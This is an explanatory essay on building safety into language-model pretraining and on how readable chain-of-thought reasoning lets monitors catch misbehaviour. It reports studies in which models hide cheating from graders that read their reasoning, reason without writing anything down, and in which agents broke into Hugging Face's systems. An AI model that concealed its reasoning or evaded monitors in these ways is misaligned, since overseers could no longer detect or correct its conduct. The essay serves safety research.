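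Moving knowledge that a model has already learned is also difficult. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous biology knowledge into removable parts of a finished model. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on the hazardous biology test after the researchers removed those parts. Their full method left less of this knowledge behind, but needed a separate cleanup step to remove the rest.

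The more reliable remedy is to correct the data and repeat pretraining. That would take about five days on 128 chips for one of the Deep Ignorance models, but it could take weeks or months for a leading company's far larger model. If the filter deleted too much harmless biology, the developer can restore at least some of that knowledge with a much shorter period of extra training. A developer who is unsure where to set the threshold therefore has a reason to delete too much rather than too little.

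## Teaching safe behaviour during pretraining

Filtering the training data can remove dangerous knowledge, but it does less to change how a model behaves. To influence behaviour, developers can pretrain the model on many examples of harmful material being handled well. Post-training also provides such examples, but far fewer, and only after the model has learned from everything else. Researchers who teach safety earlier hope that doing so will reduce capability less and that the safe behaviour will persist through later fine-tuning.

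They usually measure harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. Most of their models are very small by commercial standards.

### Rewriting harmful documents

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote those scoring 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation between a parent and a child about the picture. The model turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics involved.

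The team pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data and gave them all the same post-training, which included safety examples. At that point every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, with no harmful examples:

| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after mathematics fine-tuning | Average of nine general tests |
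|---|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% | Not reported |
| With ethics articles added as well | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Training only on the safest documents made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because it had never seen harmful material and had not learned how to respond to it. The full set of changes halved how often the model complied with such requests, with no loss on the general tests. But those tests could have missed some losses. For example, all the models scored 27–29% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, so they had very little of the knowledge it tests to begin with.

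The researchers then added a warning tag at random points in harmful documents, so that the model learned to predict the tag near such text. When the finished model writes an answer, a search program keeps several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag. This lowered harmful compliance to 8.4%, compared with about 30% when the researchers taught the tag only in post-training. The search also requires more computing, which the general tests don't measure. With ten continuations in progress, the setting used in later tests, the model needs at least ten times as much computing as it does to write one answer.

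The team called its models SafeLM and reported no increase in false refusals. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues later found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, roughly twice as many as their own models. When they replaced its post-training with theirs, it refused 17.3% but became easier to jailbreak. Many of the false refusals therefore came from that last stage of training rather than the rewritten documents.

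*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of data but varied when the model first saw them. Some models trained only on safe documents for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and one did so throughout. With ordinary text generation, the model that started on the safety data at 20% was the safest after fine-tuning on mathematics. With the tag-based search, starting at the beginning worked best.

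Including safety data from the start of pretraining did not reduce capability. The model trained this way averaged 37.2% on seven general tests, compared with 36.1% for the model trained only on safe documents. Most of the difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, on which the first model scored 12.7% and the second 6.0%. The rewritten documents probably preserved facts that were missing from the second model's training data.

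### A character written into the data

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate millions of writers. Post-training then teaches it to answer as one character, the assistant. Minder and colleagues tried to develop that character from the first token of pretraining instead of creating it in post-training.

They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant, and had another model write first-person comments on documents in light of those values. They inserted these comments, which averaged 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents. Half of those documents were harmful and half were harmless. A marker before each comment showed that the assistant was speaking. The comments added only about 0.55% to the training text.

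The most useful comparison is between a model that saw the comments throughout pretraining and one that saw the same comments only in its final phase. The researchers tested both on questions about the constitution and on moral dilemmas that they had not trained for. In one dilemma, an AI finds faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. The researchers ran the comparison at two sizes:

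| Advantage of starting at the first token | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Harder questions about the constitution | about 7 points | 14 points |

Against jailbreaks, the late comments worked as well as the early ones or slightly better. General capability was mostly unaffected, although the larger models trained on comments in the final phase lost a little. The dilemma results come from the probabilities the models assigned to each option, since models this small often hedged or refused when asked to choose. These results may not predict what an agent would do.

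The early start's benefit in the dilemmas also depended on post-training. Most of it disappeared when post-training used ordinary answers instead of answers in the same character as the comments.

Training the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples raised every version's compliance with plainly worded harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. The models that had seen the comments from the beginning kept their lead on the constitution and dilemma tests, but were not clearly protected against this rise. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training brought harmful compliance back to about 2% for every model, including those with ordinary pretraining. A company that controls the fine-tuning can do this much more cheaply than it can change pretraining.

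The poor result seems to contradict SafeLM's, but Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on about eight times as many examples as the mathematics set contains. They also taught values through comments, whereas SafeLM's data included many explicit refusals.

### Safety checks between passages

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can learn harmful behaviour even from harmless text, and demonstrates this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" is a useful warning, but a model that learns it may also be able to answer someone who asks how to cause heart failure.

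A small model trained on data without any statements that went from a harmful effect back to a drug still answered 43.2% of the harmful questions after safety training and some harmless fine-tuning. Removing all mention of harmful effects from the data reduced that share to nearly zero, but it also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps the warnings and teaches the model to check its own text. A program divides each document into short passages of, for example, up to 100 words. A small classifier labels each passage safe or unsafe. The program inserts the label after the passage and ends the document at the first unsafe label. The model therefore learns to judge the text it has just written and to stop if that text is unsafe. In the artificial world, this model answered 2.2% of the harmful questions and got 75.0% of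 the safe ones right.

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They report that it kept its general capability. However, the checks make answers longer, by about 3% if there is one four-token label for every 100 words (130 tokens).

To see what pretraining contributed, the researchers compared this model with one that learned the checks only in post-training. The first recognized 91.2% of unsafe responses and the second 80.4%, but the first also wrongly flagged about three more safe responses for every 100 unsafe ones in the test.

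The model also kept refusing most harmful requests after fine-tuning, as long as its developer controlled the process. It complied with none after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers, while SafeLM and an ordinary model both complied with more than 75% after the latter. The researchers had added a few of each model's original post-training examples to the fine-tuning data. They also made their own model, but not the others, begin each answer with a check. Without these two measures, it complied with 20.75% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics and 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can omit both measures, so the method offers such models little protection against deliberate misuse.

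### Transferring safety to another model

Repeating pretraining for every new model would be very expensive. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether one safety-pretrained model could pass its safety on to others. The teacher was SafeLM, and the first student was SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same design but ordinary pretraining.

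The method, on-policy distillation, trains the student on its own answers:

1. The researchers give the student a prompt taken from SafeLM's safety data.
2. The student writes an answer, which may be harmful.
3. The teacher processes that answer. At each position, it calculates how likely each possible next token would be, given what the student has written so far.
4. The training program compares these probabilities with the student's own, using only the tokens that the student considers most likely.
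5. The program adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The quantity to reduce is the KL divergence, added up over the answer:

$$\ell = \sum_l \sum_v p_l(v) \log \frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

Here $p_l(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ at position $l$, and $q_l(v)$ is the teacher's. Suppose the student has begun a harmful answer and has two likely ways to continue. It assigns 90% probability to the next instruction and 10% to a warning, while the teacher assigns 20% and 80%. The divergence at that position is 0.9 × log(4.5) + 0.1 × log(0.125), or about 1.15. If training moves the student to 30% and 70%, the divergence falls to about 0.03.

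More often, distillation trains the student on answers the teacher wrote. But a safe teacher rarely starts a harmful answer, so the student gets little practice at stopping partway through one. To preserve the student's other skills, Shang and colleagues also trained it on ordinary instruction and safety examples, weighting these at 30% and the distillation at 70%.

They then fine-tuned each model on grade-school mathematics:

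| Model | Harmful compliance, before → after fine-tuning | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher, with its own post-training | 0.16% → 0.80% | 27.42% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training | 2.58% → 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2 trained on SafeLM's answers | 0.31% → 15.47% | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2 corrected by a teacher without safety pretraining | 1.78% → 15.82% | 48.12% |
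| SmolLM2 corrected by SafeLM on its own answers | 0.16% → 5.16% | 48.20% |

Fine-tuning raised harmful compliance by 5.00 points in the student that SafeLM had corrected and by 11.58 points in the model with ordinary safety training. The student scored as well as that model on the general tests. The two middle versions of SmolLM2, each missing one part of the method, lost as much of their safety as the ordinary model, so both parts seem necessary.

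Most of the gap of almost 21 points between teacher and student probably comes from a difference in the amount of training data, although Shang and colleagues describe it as a sign that safety pretraining can weaken general ability. SafeLM's developers trained it on up to 600 billion tokens, according to the model's information page (locuslab, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*). Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) report in *SmolLM2* that they used about 11 trillion, some 18 times as many. When Maini and colleagues compared models trained on the same amount of text, the model with the safety data scored 0.1 points higher.

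The benefit was smaller for larger students. Shang and colleagues also used SafeLM to correct two Llama models, which divide text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the program first had to match up the tokens. Compared with ordinary safety training, the increase in harmful compliance was 57% smaller for SmolLM2, 46% smaller for the Llama model with three billion parameters, and 29% smaller for the one with eight billion. General scores barely changed for the smaller Llama model and rose by about two points for the larger one.

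Harmful fine-tuning data erased the advantage. In a different test, when 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the SmolLM2 student complied with 51.0% of harmful requests, compared with 57.4% for the model given ordinary safety training. When 20% or more were harmful, there was no real difference between the two models, although SafeLM complied with only 23.2% of requests at that level. The student had learned much of the teacher's behavior, but harmful fine-tuning weakened it more easily than it did in the teacher.

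The researchers also tried to transfer ignorance by using one of the Deep Ignorance models, which had never seen hazardous biology texts, to correct a student model that knew the subject. The student's score on hazardous biology fell to 31.3% and hardly changed after fine-tuning on mathematics, whereas the score of a model treated with a standard unlearning method went back up from 28.1% to 36.3%. However, the student did worse on general tests, averaging 51.4% compared with the other model's 56.9%.

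### A middle stage of training

Mid-training also avoids repeating pretraining. It comes between pretraining and post-training, and continues training the model to predict text, but on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added such a stage to pretrained Qwen3 models, using only about 200 million tokens.

For each prompt, the model first filled in a form with headings such as the user's goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then wrote its reasoning and an answer. A larger model discarded poor examples. The researchers used the same form for harmful requests and mathematics problems because they wanted the model to treat safety as another kind of reasoning.

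The first results look spectacular. For the model with four billion parameters, harmful compliance fell from 34.1% to 6.6%, while the average score on general tests rose from 47.6% to 73.1%. But the starting point was a raw pretrained model, and the new stage included thousands of worked answers. It is fairer to compare models that have all had post-training. In this comparison, the post-training contained no safety examples:

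| What came before or with post-training | 1.7 billion parameters: harmful compliance / general score | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety stage; post-training on a stronger model's reasoning | 37.3% / 59.1% | 29.1% / 67.8% | 20.4% / 77.6% |
| Data from *Safety Pretraining* | 37.1% / 59.8% | 17.3% / 74.6% | 15.9% / 76.3% |
| Data from *Alignment Pretraining* | 28.0% / 60.7% | 14.5% / 73.3% | 18.0% / 76.8% |
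| Safety mid-training | 11.2% / 61.7% | 7.6% / 74.9% | 5.1% / 78.2% |

Safety mid-training gave the lowest harmful compliance at every size and raised general scores by 2.6, 7.1 and 0.6 points compared with the first row. The 0.6-point gain could be due to chance, so the evidence for a large reduction in harmful compliance is much stronger than the evidence for a negative safety tax.

Safety also lasted through reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues left safety out of that stage, the mid-trained four-billion-parameter model ended up 1.4 points less safe than when they included it, compared with 13.2 points for the same model without mid-training.

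When the examples contained only harmful prompts, the model complied with no harmful requests but refused many more harmless ones. A mixture with 25% harmful prompts worked best overall.

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that safety has to be taught early. It compared two ways of training the same pretrained model on the same reasoning examples. Ordinary fine-tuning left harmful compliance at 22.8%, while mid-training lowered it to 7.5% and gave a higher general score. Both kinds of training began at the same point, so the difference must come from the procedure. One possible reason is that mid-training teaches the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers.

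### Safety training that lasted

Safety taught entirely after pretraining can also last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents with simulated tools. Most of the tasks were legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. One model guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, but after safety training it asked for the dose.

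Plaut trained four open-weight models for safety and then for helpfulness, and calculated how much of the safety gain remained:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here $S$ is a model's average safety score after the named training. A persistence of 0 means that helpfulness training removed the whole safety gain, and 1 means that it removed none. The average persistence was 0.84. When the order of training was reversed, safety training removed almost all of the gain in helpfulness.

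Models that became safer generally became less helpful. Across all the training schedules, the changes in safety accounted for 77% of the variation in the changes in helpfulness. Training for both goals at once did not avoid the trade-off, even though the training data included agents that did well on both. Plaut could not rule out that the safety lasted because the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much, in which case its persistence would not be an advantage.

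These results differ from those for chatbots partly because the later training was different. Plaut's second stage rewarded helpful behavior on the same kind of task, with the same tools. Mathematics fine-tuning gives a model no practice in deciding whether to refuse, so the model may lose that habit more easily.

### From small models to frontier models

None of these experiments pretrained a model with more than four billion parameters, and the mid-training study used models with up to eight billion. Frontier models are far larger, and evidence about how the results change with size is mixed.

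The most encouraging trend is in the moral dilemmas, where the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 to 19 points as training compute increased about ninefold. Minder and colleagues suggest that small experiments may underestimate the benefit of teaching values early, but they compared only two scales and describe the effect at frontier scale as an open question.

Other advantages of safety pretraining shrank as models got larger. Li and colleagues found that larger models became much better at recognizing unsafe text from post-training alone, although safety pretraining still helped at every size they tried. In the transfer study, SafeLM protected the largest student least. A frontier model might learn from a few thousand post-training examples what a small model needs billions of tokens to learn, in which case changing pretraining would add less.

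Frontier models also go through much more training after pretraining than the models in these experiments, which mostly used short rounds of fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues point out that some companies now use about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, while Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning used only 5,000 prompts. Safe behaviour that lasts through a few thousand mathematics problems might not last through months of training on long tasks, where an agent may earn a higher reward by ignoring a limit.

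The effect of safety data on capability is just as uncertain at that scale, because a model that scores barely above guessing on MMLU cannot show whether the data would make a much stronger model worse at medicine or law.

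## Readable reasoning and the choice of architecture

Readable reasoning is a useful safety property that developers got by accident, unlike the mechanisms described so far. They trained models to write out a chain of thought because doing so made the models better at mathematics and programming, but another model, called a monitor, can also read this text for signs of cheating or deception. Investigators can read it too. Outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that they relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

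*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this property useful but fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who wrote it. A developer who wants to keep reasoning readable may have to turn down an improvement. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a new algorithm that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The safety tax is then the capability the developer gives up by not using the algorithm.

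### Why models write their reasoning down

Suppose a model is a stack of 60 layers, and a problem takes 6,000 steps that must happen in order, with each layer doing one step. The model can do only 60 steps before it reaches the top of the stack. To continue, it has to write a token, which goes back in at the bottom with the rest of the text. It therefore needs at least 100 tokens to solve the problem, and a monitor can read all of them.

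The model could write less if its network did more steps per token, which depends on the architecture, or if it had learned a shorter way to solve the problem, which usually depends on training.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behavior. OpenAI measured it with 13 evaluations of three kinds. In the first kind, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. In the second, a problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In the third, researchers can establish independently whether the model cheated, and the monitor has to predict whether it did.

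The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate) multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears (the true negative rate):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work has a g-mean² of 0.76. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Plain accuracy would be misleading. If a model cheats in 1% of its runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, but its g-mean² is zero.

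In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. There were exceptions, such as a test of whether the model agreed with users to please them, where monitorability was very low. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the code for calculating the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

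### The monitorability tax

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold. It trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. At equal capability, a small model that reasoned for a long time was generally easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly.

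The small model's extra reasoning makes it more expensive to run. These invented figures show the choice:

| Option | Tokens written | Computing per token | Total computing | Capability | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 70 | 0.50 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 73 | 0.55 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 70 | 0.75 |

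OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" in two ways. The first is the extra computing the small model needs to match the capability of the large model when the large model reasons briefly. The small model needs twice as much, so the tax is 100%. The second is the capability a developer gives up by not using that extra computing to let the large model reason for longer. This tax is three points of capability, and it is closer to the safety tax as defined earlier. OpenAI describes the capability loss in its experiment as small and the gain in monitorability as large.

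The calculation leaves out waiting time. If the small model writes tokens four times as fast, the user still waits five times as long as for the large model's brief answer. The exchange is also possible only if the small model can reach the required capability, so it doesn't help a customer who needs the best a large model can do. The evidence is also limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. OpenAI measured capability on the same kinds of task used in training, and the small models might do worse on others.

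An option that uses less compute is to ask the model a follow-up question after it answers, such as whether it used the hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning it produces in response. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this generally improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The developer needs to generate the extra text only in cases that seem worth a closer look.

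### Better pretraining means less writing

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues reported on how OpenAI's models change from pretraining onward. They used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it follows instructions about what its chain of thought should look like (controllability). A high score on either suggests that the model will be harder to monitor.

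The main finding about pretraining concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing anything down. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

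This result is a problem for anyone hoping to keep the property without losing capability, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. Perplexity is also falling fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asked all the leading companies to publish figures for both. But a correlation across model generations can't isolate the effect of pretraining, since newer models usually differ in other ways too.

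Both of OpenAI's measures also describe what a model can do, and a model that could skip its written reasoning may still write it out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning, although it can omit information when told to.

### What OpenAI says about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The model was more capable and better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its chain of thought revealed less about any misbehavior. OpenAI acknowledged this in the model's system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length.

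Part of the reason is that Astra writes fewer reasoning tokens, which reduces the cost of an answer but gives a monitor less to read. When Astra did write at length, its reasoning still gave the monitors enough information in OpenAI's ordinary tests. Tomek Korbak, lead author on the 2025 paper and by then at OpenAI, added that the monitors OpenAI actually uses, which check both reasoning and actions, still worked reliably.

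Controllability, or how often a model follows instructions about its own reasoning, rose to 60.9% in Astra for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% in Sol and 1.7% in GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra on mathematics without a chain of thought and estimated that it could solve problems that take a person about 30 minutes. Based on the LessWrong essay, Astra's general ability would suggest only five to nine minutes. The Institute's estimate may be too high, because some of the questions may have been in Astra's training data.

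OpenAI wrote that if later models declined by a similar amount, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehavior. It promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not name the limit. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

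### What others report about Astra's design

Around the time of the release, The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, sends the same text through some of its layers several times before it writes a token. The model needs no extra parameters for this, though each pass takes computing. If the 60-layer model from the earlier example repeated 20 of its layers, the results would be:

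| Passes through the repeated layers | Steps per token | Minimum tokens for 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | 120 | 50 |
| 100 | 2,040 | 3 |

A monitor would have a good deal to read with four passes but almost nothing with a hundred. The alarm that followed the report was mostly about the hundred-pass case.

According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 were the ordinary model in the table, Astra could be no deeper than the second row. Korbak attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture. The LessWrong essay accepts that OpenAI used only a little recurrent depth but doubts that capability explains the whole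 drop, because it was much larger than earlier trends suggested.

In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had little control over their chains of thought, and that more post-training reduced it further. According to Korbak, this trend reversed with Astra, whose control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki gives several causes for the longer-term decline in monitorability, including that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning as well.

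The cause of the decline in readability determines how much capability a developer would have to give up to reverse it. If recurrent depth caused most of the decline, the developer could restore readability by giving up whatever performance the technique added. If better pretraining did, there is no single component to remove, and the developer would have to accept a less capable model. OpenAI's November study supports the company's claim that monitorability would have fallen even without a new design, but it doesn't rule out architecture as a cause, since some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning.

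Competition makes either sacrifice harder. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. Korbak hoped that the leading companies would agree never to train a frontier model whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Without such an agreement, a company that limits depth for the sake of monitoring could lose customers to one that doesn't.

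### When ordinary training helps

Some training makes reasoning more readable without aiming to. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats better monitorability as a by-product of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. One reason to expect this, according to OpenAI's 2025 study, is that the training favors whatever reasoning helps reach a correct answer, so the useful steps tend to end up in the text. In two of the study's large training runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little.

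A developer who wants better reasoning would do this training anyway, so the improvement requires no extra training. But OpenAI warned that two runs could not rule out a decline at larger scale, and the rise in Astra's controllability shows that reinforcement learning can also make monitoring harder.

How much a model's reasoning reveals depends heavily on what the training rewards. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run where the grading took the chain of thought into account, the share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

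Hiding the reasoning from the grader is easy, but it rules out some useful training. The Frontier Model Forum brief cites process supervision, which rewards good steps as well as good answers. This may make a model safer in other ways, and the brief acknowledges that future research could support using it even if it makes reasoning harder to monitor.

### Training for monitorability

Astra seemed unable to make its reasoning easier to monitor when asked to. Anwar and colleagues instead added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows.

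For each prompt, the model writes $n$ chains of thought and an output after each. The training program then calculates how likely each output would have been after every one of the chains. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability of output $i$ after chain $k$. Leaving out an adjustment for the output's length, the reward for chain $i$ is

$$r_i = \log \frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

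Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain but 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because a monitor would learn nothing about the output from reading the chain.

The method concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, so that the words keep their ordinary meaning. It requires no examples of misbehavior and no monitor during training, but it uses extra computing because scoring every output after every chain in a group of $n$ takes $n^2$ calculations, or 64 for a group of eight.

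In one test, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reason more briefly. On GPQA-Diamond, this lowered its monitorability from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale scored by another model. They then applied their method:

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Saving in reasoning length kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (expert-level science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
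| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

If the shorter style had cut a typical chain from 10,000 tokens to 4,000, keeping 80.2% of the saving would leave a chain of about 5,200 tokens. That is 30% longer than the shortened version but still about half the length of the original. Scores on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved.

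The reasoning grew more, to 4.5 times its original length, in a small coding model whose earlier training had left its reasoning almost useless to a monitor. The share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, and the share of programs that really worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Length alone did not produce the improvement in monitoring, since the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating when the researchers simply rewarded a version of the model for writing more.

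The method has had mixed results on models that had nothing wrong with them. With a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, monitors became better at predicting unsafe answers on three benchmarks, and the reasoning got slightly shorter. With the original GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger version of the training made the chains of reasoning 62% longer. The share of chains containing a passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, which could easily be chance.

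Anwar and colleagues say further work must show whether the gains persist through later training, especially as models get better at working without a chain of thought. They have not yet extended the method to agents on long tasks, where scoring alternative continuations would take more computation. The method can make the written reasoning more informative, but it doesn't stop a model from becoming able to work without that reasoning.

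### Building parts that a monitor can watch

A monitor could avoid depending on written reasoning if it could detect which parts of the network were active. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose a model with separate modules for dangerous subjects such as virology and hacking. The design extends mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, these subnetworks often have no clear subject. Watts and Sokol would use labeled data, along with methods such as gradient routing, to make each module learn a specific subject.

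The text would pass through a shared section for general planning, then one or more modules, then another shared section for producing the output. The monitor would read the router's choices. Heavy use of the virology module might only mean that a student is asking about vaccines, so Watts and Sokol would look for combinations, such as virology together with the parts trained on deception and long-term strategy. The system could then switch off one module, whereas Claude Fable 5 hands the whole request to a weaker model.

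Reading the router's choices should take very little computing. Using a language model to read every chain of thought is more expensive, and Watts and Sokol cite an OpenAI figure that puts it at 20% of the cost of running the monitored model in some cases. They expect their own design to have a penalty of around 6%, based on Shilov and colleagues' work with selective gradient masking. If both figures held, the modular model would be cheaper to monitor. But the 6% comes from a small model with one removable subject, and a design with many modules might have a larger penalty. It might also need more parameters, and someone would have to label the training data.

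Nobody has tested the design, but Watts and Sokol propose five experiments. The first would train a small model from scratch to see whether the modules it uses reveal what it is doing when it writes no reasoning. Another would measure how much capability the design loses compared with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that needs about the same compute to train or run. They hope for a gap below 10%. The design would fail if dangerous knowledge leaked into the shared sections, or if later reinforcement learning moved it there. The last experiment would try to convert a finished model by copying part of it, training the copy on one subject and merging it back. They expect this to separate the subjects less well than building the modules in from the start.

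## The argument that some safety must be designed in

Some engineers and AI researchers go further than Watts and Sokol and argue that certain kinds of safety have to be designed in, because nobody can add them well later. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Early choices of data, objective and architecture fix some of the properties that make a system safe.
2. A later addition can restrict the system or overwrite parts of it, but cannot supply those properties.
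3. A late addition will therefore fail, be easy to remove, or reduce capability.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because almost every safety mechanism reduces capability a little. That would be true of a filter that takes little compute, and also of selective gradient masking, which is a designed-in method. To be useful to a developer, the argument has to show that mechanisms added late reduce capability more than early design choices that give the same protection.

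### Three meanings of "must"

"Safety must be designed in" can mean that adding it later is impossible, that adding it later is more expensive, or that people can easily undo a later addition. If adding it later is impossible, a developer who needs it should include it from the start. If adding it later is only more expensive, the developer can compare the cost of adding it early with the cost of adding it later. If people can easily undo a later addition, how much that matters depends on who can change the model's parameters. Anyone can alter an open-weight model, but customers can't change the parameters of a model that runs on a company's own servers.

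Hardly any safety mechanism is impossible to add later, because a developer can always start again. For example, a light curtain can't stop a press mid-stroke if the press has a full-revolution clutch, but a factory can replace the clutch. For a language model, "impossible to add later" makes most sense if it means impossible to add without repeating pretraining.

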